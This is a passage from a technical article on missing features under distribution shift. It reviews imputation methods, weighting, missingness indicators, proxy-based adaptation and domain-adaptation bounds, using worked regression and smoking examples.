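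The remedy is to condition the random draws on $Y$ as well as $X_2$. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, give the general rule that random imputation of training data must use the outcome and deterministic imputation must not. But the outcome is unknown at deployment, so a team that trains with the recommended form of multiple imputation has to switch to another method then.

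Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated how such switches affect clinical risk models. They generated 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation, with two features and a binary outcome that affected 20% of patients. One feature was missing from 10%, 20% or 50% of records. Each dataset used one of five missingness mechanisms, and the mechanism could differ between development and validation. Combined with other settings, these choices gave 600 scenarios, each repeated 100 times. The joint distribution of features and outcome stayed the same, so the study tested missingness shift but not covariate shift.

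If users must enter every feature, multiple imputation that included the outcome was the best way to handle incomplete development and validation data in most scenarios. If the model has to accept gaps, the safest choice was to use the same method at every stage. For example, filling gaps with the mean at deployment made models developed with any other method poorly calibrated, so their predicted risks did not match the observed frequencies. Tsvetanova and colleagues report that QRISK, a British tool for estimating cardiovascular risk, was developed using multiple imputation with the outcome but fills gaps with a mean or mode in use. They recommend separate models for complete and incomplete records.

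The paper covers changing missingness mechanisms in only a few sentences, so its evidence on them is thinner than the design suggests. In the one case it describes in detail, missingness depended on the other feature in the development data, but on both features and the outcome in the validation data. Only multiple imputation that included the outcome gave an unbiased estimate of performance on complete records. Refitting the imputation models on the validation data reduced the bias of other methods but did not remove it. The unbiased estimate is hard to reconcile with the paper's other result that every method was biased when missingness depended on both features and the outcome in both datasets. The finding that a team should use one method throughout is also partly true by construction, because the study measures deployment performance on validation data whose missing values have been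 handled as they would be in use.

### Imputers face a covariate shift of their own

A team can only train an imputer on records where the feature is present, but then applies it to records where the feature is absent. Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, show that this is a covariate shift whenever the chance of a gap depends on the observed features. If values are missing at random, the distribution of feature $i$ given the observed features is the same in both groups of records. The distribution of the observed features themselves is not. Weighting each training record by

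$$w_i(x_o) = \frac{p(x_o \mid \text{feature } i \text{ missing})}{p(x_o \mid \text{feature } i \text{ observed})} \;\propto\; \frac{1 - \eta_i(x_o)}{\eta_i(x_o)}$$

corrects for the difference, where $\eta_i(x_o)$ is the probability that feature $i$ is observed. If a hospital has a blood test for 80% of its young patients and 20% of its old ones, for instance, the weights are 0.25 for the young and 4 for the old. The imputer then concentrates on old patients, who have most of the gaps.

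Their algorithm starts by filling every gap with a rough value and then revises the incomplete features one at a time. For each feature it does the following:

1. It fits a logistic regression that predicts from the other features whether this one is observed, and converts the probabilities into weights.
2. It limits extreme weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles, and raises all weights to a power chosen by cross-validation to reduce their variability.
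3. It fits a weighted model for the feature on the records that contain it, and replaces the filled values with the new predictions.

The cycle repeats until the filled values settle.

Shannon and colleagues compared this weighted procedure with the unweighted version on eight datasets, using linear models, random forests and neural networks as imputers. They removed about 30% of the values of up to four features and simulated 245 set-ups per dataset. On average, weighting reduced the root mean squared error of the filled values by 3%. It reduced the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the distributions of filled and true values are, by 7%. The error fell in 20 of the 24 combinations of dataset and imputer, and the Wasserstein distance fell in 23.

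Weighting helped the more flexible imputers less and sometimes made neural networks worse, a pattern also seen in other uses of importance weighting. Shannon and colleagues prove that if the class of imputers contains the true conditional mean, the weighted and unweighted versions have the same optimum, so weighting can only add variance. Better imputation didn't always lead to better predictions. In a letter-recognition task, a boosted-tree classifier did about as well with the missing values left in as with any of the imputation methods.

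The correction covers only part of the joint problem, because it lets the distribution of the observed features differ in records with missing values but requires $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ to stay the same. In the regression example, $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ changes. A linear imputer is also well specified there, so weighting the source records to match the target's distribution of $X_2$ would leave the coefficient at −0.3.

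### Using the gap as information

Missing-data indicators let a model use the fact that a value is missing as evidence. Pattern sub-models do this more thoroughly by fitting a separate predictor for each combination of observed features. Both methods estimate $p(y \mid x_o, \text{mask})$, which a team can always estimate from training records with the same gaps, because each record shows its mask and its observed values. Estimating $p(y \mid x_o)$ is harder because it also covers patients with other masks, who may be missing some of the values in $x_o$. Catoire and colleagues show that multiple imputation can do this if the mask doesn't depend on the missing values once the observed values and the outcome are known. This condition is weaker than missing at random in prediction, where the outcome is unknown, because it allows the chance of a gap to depend on the outcome.

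Sub-models need more data because each pattern of missing features gets its own model. With $p$ features that can be missing, there are $2^p$ patterns, and some are rare. Catoire and colleagues tested the methods on 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, of whom 21.7% had severe injuries. They used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Pattern sub-models scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with indicators 0.299. But in the four patterns with 15 patients or fewer, the sub-models did worse than multiple imputation.

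These results are weak evidence for any ranking of the methods. Predicting 21.7% for every patient would score 0.170. The sub-models did barely better than that, and both forms of multiple imputation did much worse. Catoire and colleagues attribute the poor result with indicators to the lack of interactions between indicators and features, the same restriction that hurt the linear model above. That can't explain why multiple imputation without indicators also did worse than a constant prediction.

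A larger study, *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit from indicators. It predicted bloodstream infections caused by central venous catheters within the next seven days, using 30,862 catheter episodes from 2012 and 2013 at a hospital in Leuven, 970 of which led to an infection. It compared simple filling, carrying the last value forward, regression, multiple imputation, mixed models and random forests over 100 random splits into training and validation data.

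Indicators with a fixed filled value did best among the methods used alone, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.782 on the best day, compared with 0.776 for filling with the median or most common value and 0.768 for regression imputation. This area is the probability that the model ranks a patient who develops an infection above one who doesn't. Adding indicators to a mixed model raised the area only to 0.783. Using the outcome in multiple imputation made no clear difference, which Gao and colleagues attribute to how weakly the features and the outcome predict each other.

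Indicators help because hospital staff order a test when they are worried about a patient, so an absent result often means that the patient seemed well. Gao and colleagues warn that a change in procedure can destroy this signal. If managers required nurses to tick a box for every routine check, an entry would no longer mean that anyone was worried. The drug ciclosporin, one of the study's predictors, was rarely ordered after 2017, so a model that had learned from its absence in 2012 and 2013 would then receive records in which it was absent for almost everyone. The study didn't measure this effect, because it split the data at random and its training and validation data came from the same two years.

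### Training the imputer for the task

An imputer can also be trained with the predictor, so that its filled values improve the prediction as well as resemble the true values. In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026) tested whether this helps when the pattern of missing values differs between training and use. Their method starts from whichever standard imputer gives the best validation accuracy. A neural network, trained jointly with a small classifier, then adds a correction to each filled value. The training loss penalizes both large corrections and poor reconstruction of values that the method hides on purpose.

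The shift experiments used 36 complete datasets, from which the researchers removed values. In some experiments, they kept the missingness mechanism fixed and changed the rate of missing values between training and test. The joint method achieved on average 82% of the accuracy possible with complete data, while the standard methods achieved 69% to 70%. In others, they kept the rate fixed and changed the mechanism, and the joint method achieved 84%, compared with 72% for the best standard method.

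The averages hide large differences between cases. The table compares the joint method with whichever standard method had the highest test accuracy in each case.

| Missing in training | Missing in test | Mean gain in accuracy, in percentage points | Share of cases won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −1.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +12.4 | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | +8.7 | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −1.5 | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | +14.3 | 82% |
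| 30% | 70% | +10.6 | 82% |

In the cases where the method helps, at least half the test values are missing. This pattern fits the figures better than Salvador and colleagues' conclusion that the method helps when the shift is large. Going from 10% to 30% missing is as large an increase as going from 30% to 50%, yet the method loses in the first case and gains 14.3 points in the second. The method also hides extra values during training, so part of its advantage may come from training with more missing values.

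The results are just as uneven when the missingness mechanism changes between training and test. The joint method gained 15.4 to 17.8 points when the test values were missing not at random, but lost 1.3 to 2.7 points when they were missing at random. In tests on 98 datasets without any mismatch, the joint method recovered 89.3% of the accuracy achieved with complete data, and filling with the column mean recovered 89.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

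Accurate imputation was also only weakly related to accurate prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.32 for the method that handles missing values at test time. In the regression example, the imputation error determines the risk exactly, but only because one feature is missing and the predictor is fixed and linear. With many features, imputing an unimportant one accurately does not improve the prediction.

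Like the clinical simulation, these experiments left the joint distribution of features and labels unchanged. Task-aware training would not have solved the regression example either, because the best correction it could learn from source labels gives a slope of 0.1.

### When a simple remedy is enough

Each remedy depends on some quantity being the same in training and deployment. The table lists that quantity for each remedy, assuming squared-error risk and enough data to fit the model.

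| Remedy | Where it is suitable | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Filling with zero or the mean, no retraining | The predictor gives the feature little weight | The feature's typical distance from the filled value |
| Filling with zero or the mean, then training a flexible model | Training records have the same kinds of gap | The mean of $y$ given $x_o$ and the mask |
| Conditional-mean imputation | The complete-data predictor is linear in the missing features | The mean of $x_m$ given $x_o$ |
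| Multiple imputation with averaged predictions | The complete-data predictor may be nonlinear | The whole distribution $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ |
| Indicators or pattern sub-models | Training records have the same kinds of gap, with enough of each | The mean of $y$ given $x_o$ and the mask |
| Deleting incomplete training records | All deployment records are complete | The mean of $y$ given all features, between complete source records and the target |
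| Reduced predictor | The feature is absent from every target record | The mean of $y$ given $x_o$ |

The two imputation rows also require that the complete-data predictor is correct for the target and that knowing which values are missing adds no further information about those values or the label.

When a feature is missing from all the target data, the reduced predictor is usually the simplest choice. It avoids a separate imputation model and requires only that the mean of $y$ given $x_o$ be stable. Sufficiency guarantees this stability under any covariate shift that creates no new combinations of features.

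The reduced predictor can also be enough after a harmful shift if the team can obtain some labelled target records and refit the model on them. In the regression example, estimating the slope from 50 such records would add only about 0.11 to the lowest achievable risk of 5.5, whereas keeping the source slope adds 2.88.

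## What can unlabelled deployment data reveal about the missing features?

Unlabelled target records show how the observed features are distributed at deployment. The right prediction also depends on $p_T(x_m \mid x_o)$, and many such distributions fit the same records. A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In the regression example, the best target slope for $X_2$ is not identifiable from unlabelled records, however many the team collects.

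### Two targets that look the same

Since $X_2 = -3X_1 + e$, its variance is $9\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) + \mathrm{Var}(e)$, which is 10 in the source and 18 in the target. So far we have attributed the increase to a larger variance of $e$ (target A below), but a larger variance of $X_1$ explains it equally well (target B).

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of $X_1$ | 1 | 17/9 |
| Variance of $e$ | 9 | 1 |
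| Variance of $X_2$ | 18 | 18 |
| Average $X_1$ when $X_2 = 6$ | −1 | −1.89 |
| Best slope for $X_2$ | 0.5 | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| Risk of the best slope | 5.5 | 1.94 |
| Risk of the source slope, 0.1 | 8.38 | 1.98 |
| Risk of the other target's best slope | 9.06 | 5.5 |

Both targets are covariate shifts on complete records, and $X_2$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 18 in both, so the team can't use any test on unlabelled records to tell them apart, or even to tell whether it needs to adapt. In target B the source slope is almost optimal, and changing it to 0.5 would nearly triple the risk.

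Every other split of the variance also fits, so the slope could be anything from 0 to 1. If $X_1$ and $e$ can be correlated in the target, the slope is unbounded. A team could choose the slope with the smallest worst-case risk, but it still wouldn't know which target it had.

### Why weighting on the observed feature fails

Weighting each source record by $w(x_2) = p_T(x_2)/p_S(x_2)$ turns the source distribution into

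$$w(x_2)\,p_S(x_1, x_2, y) = p_T(x_2)\;p_S(x_1 \mid x_2)\;p(y \mid x_1, x_2).$$

Only the first factor on the right comes from the target. All source records with $X_2 = 6$ get the same weight, so their average $X_1$ is still −1.8 and the prediction for them is still 0.6. Weighting changes how often each value of $X_2$ occurs, but not the distribution of $X_1$ at that value, so the slope stays at 0.1.

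The weighted sample in effect represents a third target, in which $X_1$ has variance 1.72, $e$ has variance 1.08 and the two are slightly correlated. The unlabelled records are as consistent with this target as with A and B. Weights based on both features would give the right answer, but Zhao and Deng (2026) point out in *Doubly robust target inference for generalized linear regression with completely missing covariates* that nobody can estimate a density ratio involving features missing from the target data.

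### Assumptions that make the source predictor correct

If $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ is the same in both domains, so is $p(y \mid x_o)$. Unlabelled target records can never show that this assumption is false, because any distribution of $x_o$ can be combined with the source's $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ to make a possible target distribution.

A causal diagram can help a team judge whether the assumption is plausible. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) add a selector variable, which indicates whether a record belongs to the training or test data, to the diagram. Covariate shift holds for a set of features if they *d-separate* the selector from the label, meaning they block every path along which the two could be associated. In the paper's example, a heart disease model learns that obesity predicts disease and is then applied to former smokers,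 who are often underweight and at high risk. Obesity alone does not block the path from the selector to the disease, but obesity and smoking together do.

The same criterion applies to the missing feature. In target A, the selector affects $e$ but not $X_1$, so $X_1$ has the same distribution as in the source, with variance 1. But $X_2$ is a common effect of $X_1$ and $e$, and conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent. The distribution of $X_1$ given $X_2$ therefore changes.

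Alternatively, the observed features may be sufficient for the label, and complete source records can test whether they are. In the example, $X_2$ is not sufficient, since losing $X_1$ raises the source risk by 0.9. Tasche's theorem also assumes that the target has no new combinations of features. Records without $x_m$ can test this only in part, because they can reveal new values of $x_o$ but not a familiar value of $x_o$ that now occurs with a value of $x_m$ it never had in the source.

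### Statistics and complete records from the target

Suppose a published survey gives the variance of $X_1$ in the target population as $v$. If $X_2$ still equals $-3X_1 + e$ with $e$ independent of $X_1$, then $\mathrm{Var}(e) = 18 - 9v$ and the best slope is

$$\frac{18 - 9v}{18} = 1 - \frac{v}{2}.$$

A variance of 1 gives a slope of 0.5, and a variance of 17/9 gives a slope of 1/18. An error of 0.1 in the published variance changes the slope by only 0.05.

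If the survey also reports the covariance $c$ between $X_1$ and $X_2$, the team needs no assumption about how $X_2$ arises. The best linear slope is then $1 + 3c/18$, which is 0.5 in target A, where $c = -3$. The variance $v$ of $X_2$ alone still limits the possible slopes, because the size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If $v = 1$, $c$ lies between −4.24 and 4.24, and the slope lies between 0.29 and 1.71. The source slope of 0.1 is outside this range, so the team would know that its predictor was outdated, but not what the right slope was.

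A published mean is less useful because it determines the average prediction, $3E_T[X_1] + E_T[X_2]$, and therefore the intercept, but not the slope. For some purposes, though, a mean is enough. *Causal effect on a target population* (2021) studies how to transfer a treatment effect to a population whose data lack some of the covariates that modify it. If the effect is linear in the covariates, a missing covariate influences the average effect only through its mean. A researcher can then try plausible values for that mean and see how much the estimated effect changes.

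These calculations are simple because the complete-data predictor is linear. Zhao and Deng show that a few low-order moments of the missing features are generally not enough to estimate a nonlinear model, such as logistic regression, in the target. The estimate requires averages of a nonlinear function of the missing features that also depends on the unknown coefficients.

A small random sample of target records with $X_1$ measured avoids this difficulty, even if the records have no labels. The team runs the complete-data predictor on each record and regresses its output on $X_2$. This also works for nonlinear predictors if the regression is flexible enough, because under covariate shift, averaging the complete-data prediction over target records with the same $x_o$ gives the right prediction for that $x_o$. In target A, estimating the slope from 50 such records adds about 0.09 to the lowest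 achievable risk, compared with 0.11 for 50 labelled records without $X_1$. The increase is slightly smaller because the labels contain the noise $\nu$ and the predictor's output does not.

With complete target records, we can also test whether $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ has changed. Regressing $X_1$ on $X_2$ gives a coefficient of about −0.17 in target A and −0.3 in the source. The difference is more than five standard errors with 50 target records.

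The sample has to be random, at least among records with the same observed features. If doctors measure $X_1$ only in patients they are worried about, the sample describes only those patients. When values are missing record by record, the target already contains some complete records, and under the conditions that Zhou and colleagues give, missing-data indicators restore the covariate shift assumption without a separate sample. *Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates* describes Kluger and colleagues' (2025) "predict-then-debias" method, which uses a small complete target sample to correct the bias that imputation introduces.

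### Labels from the target

Labelled target records give $p_T(y \mid x_o)$ directly, whether or not covariate shift holds for complete records. Very few are enough to choose between targets A and B, because the label has a variance of 10 in A and 2 in B. Ten labels without any features would identify the right target about 95% of the time. Estimating an unknown slope takes more records, because the slope could have any value instead of one of two.

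Such labels do not show how $y$ depends on the missing features in the target, which is what Zhao and Deng want to estimate. For example, the American research programme All of Us has detailed activity data from fitness trackers but lacks comprehensive dietary information such as fat intake. A researcher studying how fat intake relates to health in that population would need a second study that measured it, to serve as the source. Zhao and Deng assume that $p(x_m \mid y, x_o)$ is the same in both populations. Both datasets contain $y$ and $x_o$, so the researcher can weight source records by $p_T(y, x_o)/p_S(y, x_o)$, which gives the weighted source the same joint distribution of $y$, $x_o$ and $x_m$ as the target.

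This assumption replaces covariate shift, and the two rarely hold together when the data have changed. By Bayes' rule, Zhao and Deng's assumption implies

$$p_T(y \mid x_o, x_m) \;\propto\; p_S(y \mid x_o, x_m)\,\frac{p_T(y \mid x_o)}{p_S(y \mid x_o)}.$$

If every label value is possible for every complete record, covariate shift can hold only if the fraction is 1 for every label. So if target labels show that $p(y \mid x_o)$ has changed, either covariate shift or Zhao and Deng's assumption must be false, but we cannot tell which from the labels. In target A, weighting on $X_2$ and $Y$ would change the correct predictor, $3X_1 + X_2$, to about $4.58X_1 + 1.58X_2$ and raise the risk on complete target records from 1 to 4.10.

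### Shifts in a group that the target does not record

Unlabelled records can be enough if the team knows where the shift occurred. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, study populations made up of subgroups whose shares change while everything within each subgroup stays the same. In the simplest case, the source data include the subgroup $U$ but the target data do not, as can happen when an organisation collects sensitive demographic categories for training but does not have them at deployment. The missing feature then plays the role that the label has in label shift.

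For a hypothetical example, suppose that 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have a cough. A disease affects 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, whether or not they cough. The source has 20% smokers, so 28% of its people cough. In the target 44% cough, and solving $0.6q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.44$ gives a share of smokers $q$ of 60%. Smokers make up 43% of people with a cough in the source and 82% in the target, so the right prediction for someone with a cough rises from 15.7% to 25.5%. The general formula is

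$$p_T(y \mid x_o) \;\propto\; \sum_i p_S(y \mid x_o, U = i)\; p_S(U = i \mid x_o)\; \frac{p_T(U = i)}{p_S(U = i)} .$$

The method requires that the observed features distinguish the groups. If smokers and non-smokers coughed equally often, the target's cough rate would give no information about smoking. The unlabelled data can also partly test the assumption. A cough rate of 70% would refute it, because no mixture of the two groups could produce that rate, but any rate between 20% and 60% is consistent with it.

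In the regression example, the equivalent assumption is that only the distribution of $X_1$ has changed. The distribution of $e$ would then be fixed, and we would infer target B and a slope of 1/18 from the unlabelled records. If the real target is A, that slope has a risk of 9.06, higher than the unadapted predictor's 8.38.

### Proxies for a group that nobody records

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then consider a subgroup that is unrecorded in both domains. Their method uses two additional variables in the source domain. A *proxy* $W$ is a noisy measurement of the subgroup, such as a patient's region when subgroups are defined by income. A *concept* $C$ is an intermediate summary, such as a doctor's notes, through which the features affect the label.

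The main theorem states that $p_T(y \mid x_o)$ is identifiable from source records of $W$, $x_o$, $C$ and $y$ and target records of $x_o$ alone, under these conditions:

- Only the shares of the subgroups change, and every subgroup in the target also occurs in the source.
- Within a subgroup, the proxy is independent of all the other variables, and the features affect the label only through the concept.
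- The observed features and the proxy each have at least as many categories as there are subgroups, and they vary enough between subgroups to make the equations solvable.
- For a given concept, the label has a different distribution in each subgroup.

For a fixed concept, the proof uses one matrix of how often each pair of proxy and feature values occurs overall, and another of how often each pair occurs together with a particular label. An eigendecomposition of these matrices gives $p(W \mid U)$ without identifying which subgroup is which. This doesn't matter because the formula sums over all the subgroups. Linear equations then give the remaining source quantities, and the target's features give the new subgroup shares, as in the smoking example. A second theorem extends the result to continuous observations, but the subgroups remain discrete.

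Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which one subgroup's share rose from 10% to 90%. They designed the simulation so that an unadapted model would fail. That model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 in the target, and weighting on the observed features reduced it to 0.33, worse than random ranking. A neural network built around the assumed structure reached 0.81, while the same kind of network without it reached 0.67. A model trained on target labels reached 0.92. Results also depended on the estimator. With the noisiest proxy, an estimator based on the eigendecomposition did worse than no adaptation.

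Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid estimating the hidden variable, which can then be continuous. Their method requires the proxy and the concept in the target as well as the source. It looks for a *bridge function* $h(w, c)$ whose average over the proxy gives the right prediction in the source:

$$E_S[Y \mid c, x_o] = \int h(w, c)\, p_S(w \mid c, x_o)\, dw .$$

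In the smoking example, suppose nobody records smoking, but both domains record who owns a lighter. Smokers own one 80% of the time and non-smokers 10%. No concept is necessary, because the cough has no effect on the disease. In the source, 40% of people with a cough own a lighter and 15.7% have the disease, compared with 17.8% and 7.8% of people without a cough. The bridge function therefore has to satisfy

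$$0.400\,h(\text{lighter}) + 0.600\,h(\text{none}) = 0.157, \qquad 0.178\,h(\text{lighter}) + 0.822\,h(\text{none}) = 0.078 .$$

The solution is that $h$ is about 0.371 for lighter owners and 0.014 for everyone else. In the target, 67.3% of people with a cough own a lighter, so the prediction is 0.673 × 0.371 + 0.327 × 0.014, or 25.5%, the same as when the source recorded smoking. The disease rates in the source are 21.7% for owners and 6.3% for others, which differ from the values of $h$, and averaging them with the same weights would give only 16.6%.

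The bridge function carries over because averaging it over $p(w \mid u)$ gives the right label rate for each value of the hidden variable, and $p(w \mid u)$ does not change. Tsai and colleagues prove that, when a bridge function exists,

$$E_T[Y \mid x_o] = \int h(w, c)\, p_T(w, c \mid x_o)\, dw\, dc .$$

The proof requires that any value the hidden variable takes in the target can occur in the source. It also requires *completeness*, which means that the features and concepts vary enough to reveal any change in the hidden variable. In the example, the share of smokers must differ between people with and without a cough. Otherwise the two equations would be the same and would not determine $h$.

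Several source domains can replace the concept. For discrete variables, the number of source domains and the number of proxy categories must each be at least the number of hidden groups, and the domains must differ enough. For a continuous hidden variable, source domains can't replace the concept in general. Tsai and colleagues construct a case in which a function satisfies the bridge equation in every source domain, however many there are, but fails in the next one.

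They also tested both versions on chest X-rays, changing the relation between patient sex and the absence of findings. With radiology reports as the concept and age as the proxy, adaptation recovered much of the performance of models trained on target data. The version without reports, which used two source domains, did only slightly better than a model fitted to the pooled source data and no better than kernel estimators that used only source data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the domains may have been too few or too similar.

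Proxies may also fail to distinguish some values of the hidden variable. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an inspector who rates drone manufacturers but cannot tell some levels of quality apart. The paper groups these indistinguishable levels and proves that the right predictor is still identifiable if the source domains mix the groups in sufficiently different proportions. The proof also requires that levels within a group not differ in ways that matter for the outcome. If two levels received the same rating but led to different flight speeds, a change in their relative shares could change the right prediction without changing the ratings.

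Teams can check some of these conditions only indirectly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues write that their structural assumptions are typically untestable because nobody observes the subgroup. Rahiminasab and colleagues suggest adding better proxies or more varied domains. If the proxy data then become more varied but target predictions don't improve, the proxy may be missing the part of the shift that matters for prediction. Teams need some target labels to measure whether predictions improve.

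The table assumes covariate shift on the complete features, except in the two rows that say otherwise.

| Assumption or extra information | Data needed | What becomes identifiable | How to test the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ is unchanged | Labelled source records | $p_T(y \mid x_o)$, which equals the source version | Complete target records; target labels can also refute it |
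| Observed features are sufficient, and the target has no new feature combinations | Complete labelled source records | $p_T(y \mid x_o)$, which equals the source version | Complete source records for sufficiency; complete target records for new combinations |
| Target means and covariances of the features are known, and the complete-data predictor is linear | Published statistics and labelled source records | The best linear predictor from $x_o$ | Source records for linearity; a target sample for the statistics |
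| Complete target records are a random sample | Those records and labelled source records | $p_T(x_m \mid x_o)$ and $p_T(y \mid x_o)$ | Knowledge of how the sample was chosen; target labels for covariate shift |
| Labelled target records are a random sample (covariate shift not needed) | Target records of $x_o$ and $y$ | $p_T(y \mid x_o)$ | Knowledge of how the sample was chosen |
| $p(x_m \mid y, x_o)$ is unchanged (replaces covariate shift) | Complete labelled source records; target records of $x_o$ and $y$ | The relation between $y$ and all the features in the target | Complete labelled target records |
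| Only the shares of groups recorded in the source change | Source records with the group; unlabelled target records | The new shares and $p_T(y \mid x_o)$ | Partly by whether some mixture of groups fits the target's $x_o$; target labels |
| Only the shares of hidden discrete groups change | Source records with proxy and concept; target records of $x_o$ | $p_T(y \mid x_o)$ | Mostly untestable; target labels can check the predictions |
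| Only the distribution of a hidden variable changes, and a bridge function exists | Source and target records with proxy and concept | $E_T[Y \mid x_o]$ | Mostly untestable; target labels can check the predictions |
| The same, with discrete hidden groups and no concept | Several varied source domains with the proxy; target records of $x_o$ and the proxy | $E_T[Y \mid x_o]$ | Partly by how much the proxy varies between domains; target labels |

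## How can a model adapt when a feature is absent from the whole target domain?

When every target record lacks the same features, the target data can't show how those features relate to the others. A method has to learn the relation from the source and assume that some version of it holds in the target. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation with non-stochastic missing data*, Kirchmeyer, Gallinari and colleagues (2021) designed a model for this case that adapts, imputes and classifies at the same time. They train it on complete, labelled source records and unlabelled target records without the missing features $x_m$.

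In one application, an online advertising company wants to predict whether a person will click on a merchant's advert. If the person has visited the merchant's site before, the company can use that history, such as which products they looked at. People who are new to the merchant have no such history and also behave differently from returning visitors, so the missing features and the distribution shift have the same cause.

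### Imputing a code instead of the feature

The model does not reconstruct the missing features themselves. It works with codes, which are lists of numbers that neural networks compute from the inputs. One encoder turns the observed features into a code $z_o$, and another turns the missing features into a code $z_m$. A generator $r$ estimates the second code from the first, and a classifier $f$ uses the result:

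$$\hat z_m = r(z_o), \qquad \hat y = f(z_o, \hat z_m).$$

The modeller can compute both the real code $z_m$ and its estimate in the source domain, but only the estimate in the target domain. For example, if half of a digit's image is missing, the estimated code might indicate that the missing half probably contains a closed loop. That would help to distinguish a 6 from a 5 without reconstructing the missing pixels.

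Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The classification loss measures the classifier's errors on labelled source records.
- The imputation loss measures how far the estimated codes are from the real ones on source records.
- The adaptation loss measures how much the distribution of codes differs between source and target.

The generator is never trained on a real $z_m$ from the target. The adaptation loss is meant to compensate by making target codes resemble source codes, so that the generator receives the kind of input it was trained on.

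Kirchmeyer and colleagues use two families of measures for the difference between distributions. The adversarial version relies on a discriminator, a network that tries to tell whether a code comes from the source or the target. The corresponding measure, the $\mathcal H$-divergence, is

$$d_{\mathcal H} = 2\,\sup_{h \in \mathcal H}\big|\Pr\nolimits_S[h = 1] - \Pr\nolimits_T[h = 1]\big|,$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of available discriminators. If the best one is right 70% of the time on equal numbers of source and target codes, the divergence is 0.8. If none does better than guessing, it is zero.

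One step of adversarial training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of source records and a batch of target records, and compute their codes, including the estimated ones.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates the two batches better.
3. Adjust the encoders, generator and classifier to reduce the classification and imputation losses and to make the discriminator's task harder.

The other version uses optimal transport, which finds the way to move the source codes onto the target codes with the smallest average distance. Suppose the source codes are 1 and 4, the target codes are 2 and 6, and we use squared distance. Moving 1 to 2 and 4 to 6 gives an average of 2.5, while the opposite pairing gives 14.5, so the loss is 2.5. Training then changes the encoders to reduce this loss. An advantage over the discriminator is that the loss still shows how far apart the codes are when they don't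 overlap. A discriminator that is always right has the same accuracy whether the gap is small or large.

Kirchmeyer and colleagues also add self-training, in which a model treats its own predictions on target records as provisional labels. This is meant to bring the learned relation between codes and labels in the target closer to the one in the source. It can help when most predictions are right, but it can't correct a systematic error. In the regression example, the source model predicts $0.1X_2$ for the target, and refitting the slope to those predictions gives 0.1 again.

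### What has to stay the same

The approach rests on four assumptions:

- The observed features say something about the missing ones, since otherwise the generator can only output an average.
- The relation between the two codes, $p(z_m \mid z_o)$, is the same in source and target.
- The label depends on the codes in the same way in both domains.
- The encoders can make the two distributions of codes match without discarding what predicts the label.

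The assumption about $p(z_m \mid z_o)$ is the invariance condition from the previous section, applied to codes instead of raw features. Using codes makes the condition more flexible, because an encoder may be able to remove a change that affects the raw features.

The regression example shows when this works. The variance of $X_2$ is 10 in the source and 18 in the target. Given a single value of $X_2$, even the best discriminator would identify the domain correctly only 57% of the time. Optimal transport multiplies each source value by $\sqrt{18/10} = 1.34$, matching a source record with $X_2 = 6$ to a target record with $X_2 = 8.05$. If these two records get the same code, they also get the same prediction, 0.6. The slope for target records is then 0.1/1.34, or about 0.075.

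In target A from the previous section, the extra variance comes from $e$, and in target B it comes from $X_1$. Suppose that in a third target, C, the population has not changed, but a new instrument multiplies every reading of $X_2$ by 1.34. All three targets have the same distribution of $X_2$.

| | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best slope | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.075 |
| Risk of the best slope | 5.5 | 1.944 | 1.9 |
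| Risk of the source slope, 0.1 | 8.38 | 1.98 | 1.912 |
| Risk of the aligned slope, 0.075 | 8.76 | 1.951 | 1.9 |

Alignment is exactly right in target C, where dividing the target readings by 1.34 restores the original relations. The covariate shift assumption fails for the raw features there because the same reading now has a different meaning. Alignment happens to help slightly in target B, but in target A it moves the slope in the wrong direction, and the team could not tell this from a lower adaptation loss.

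Even in target C, a single encoder shared by both domains could not rescale $X_2$ correctly, because the value of $X_2$ alone doesn't show which domain it came from. The encoder can match the two distributions only by discarding information, for example by keeping only the sign of $X_2$. An image gives an encoder more information, since the background often reveals the domain.

### Two bounds on the error

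Kirchmeyer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model minimises an upper bound on its own target error. Bounds for domain adaptation usually have the form

$$\varepsilon_T(f) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(f) + d(p_S, p_T) + \lambda .$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates in source and target, $d$ measures the difference between the distributions of codes, and $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that any single classifier could have in the two domains. Training can reduce the first two terms on the right, but estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels.

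The two-feature problem of Johansson and colleagues shows that $\lambda$ can be large even when $d$ and the source error are zero. With the first feature alone, both are zero, but every target prediction is wrong. Any rule that uses only this feature is wrong in the target as often as it is right in the source, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound on the target error rate is 100%. The problem violates the assumption that $p(z_m \mid z_o)$ is stable.

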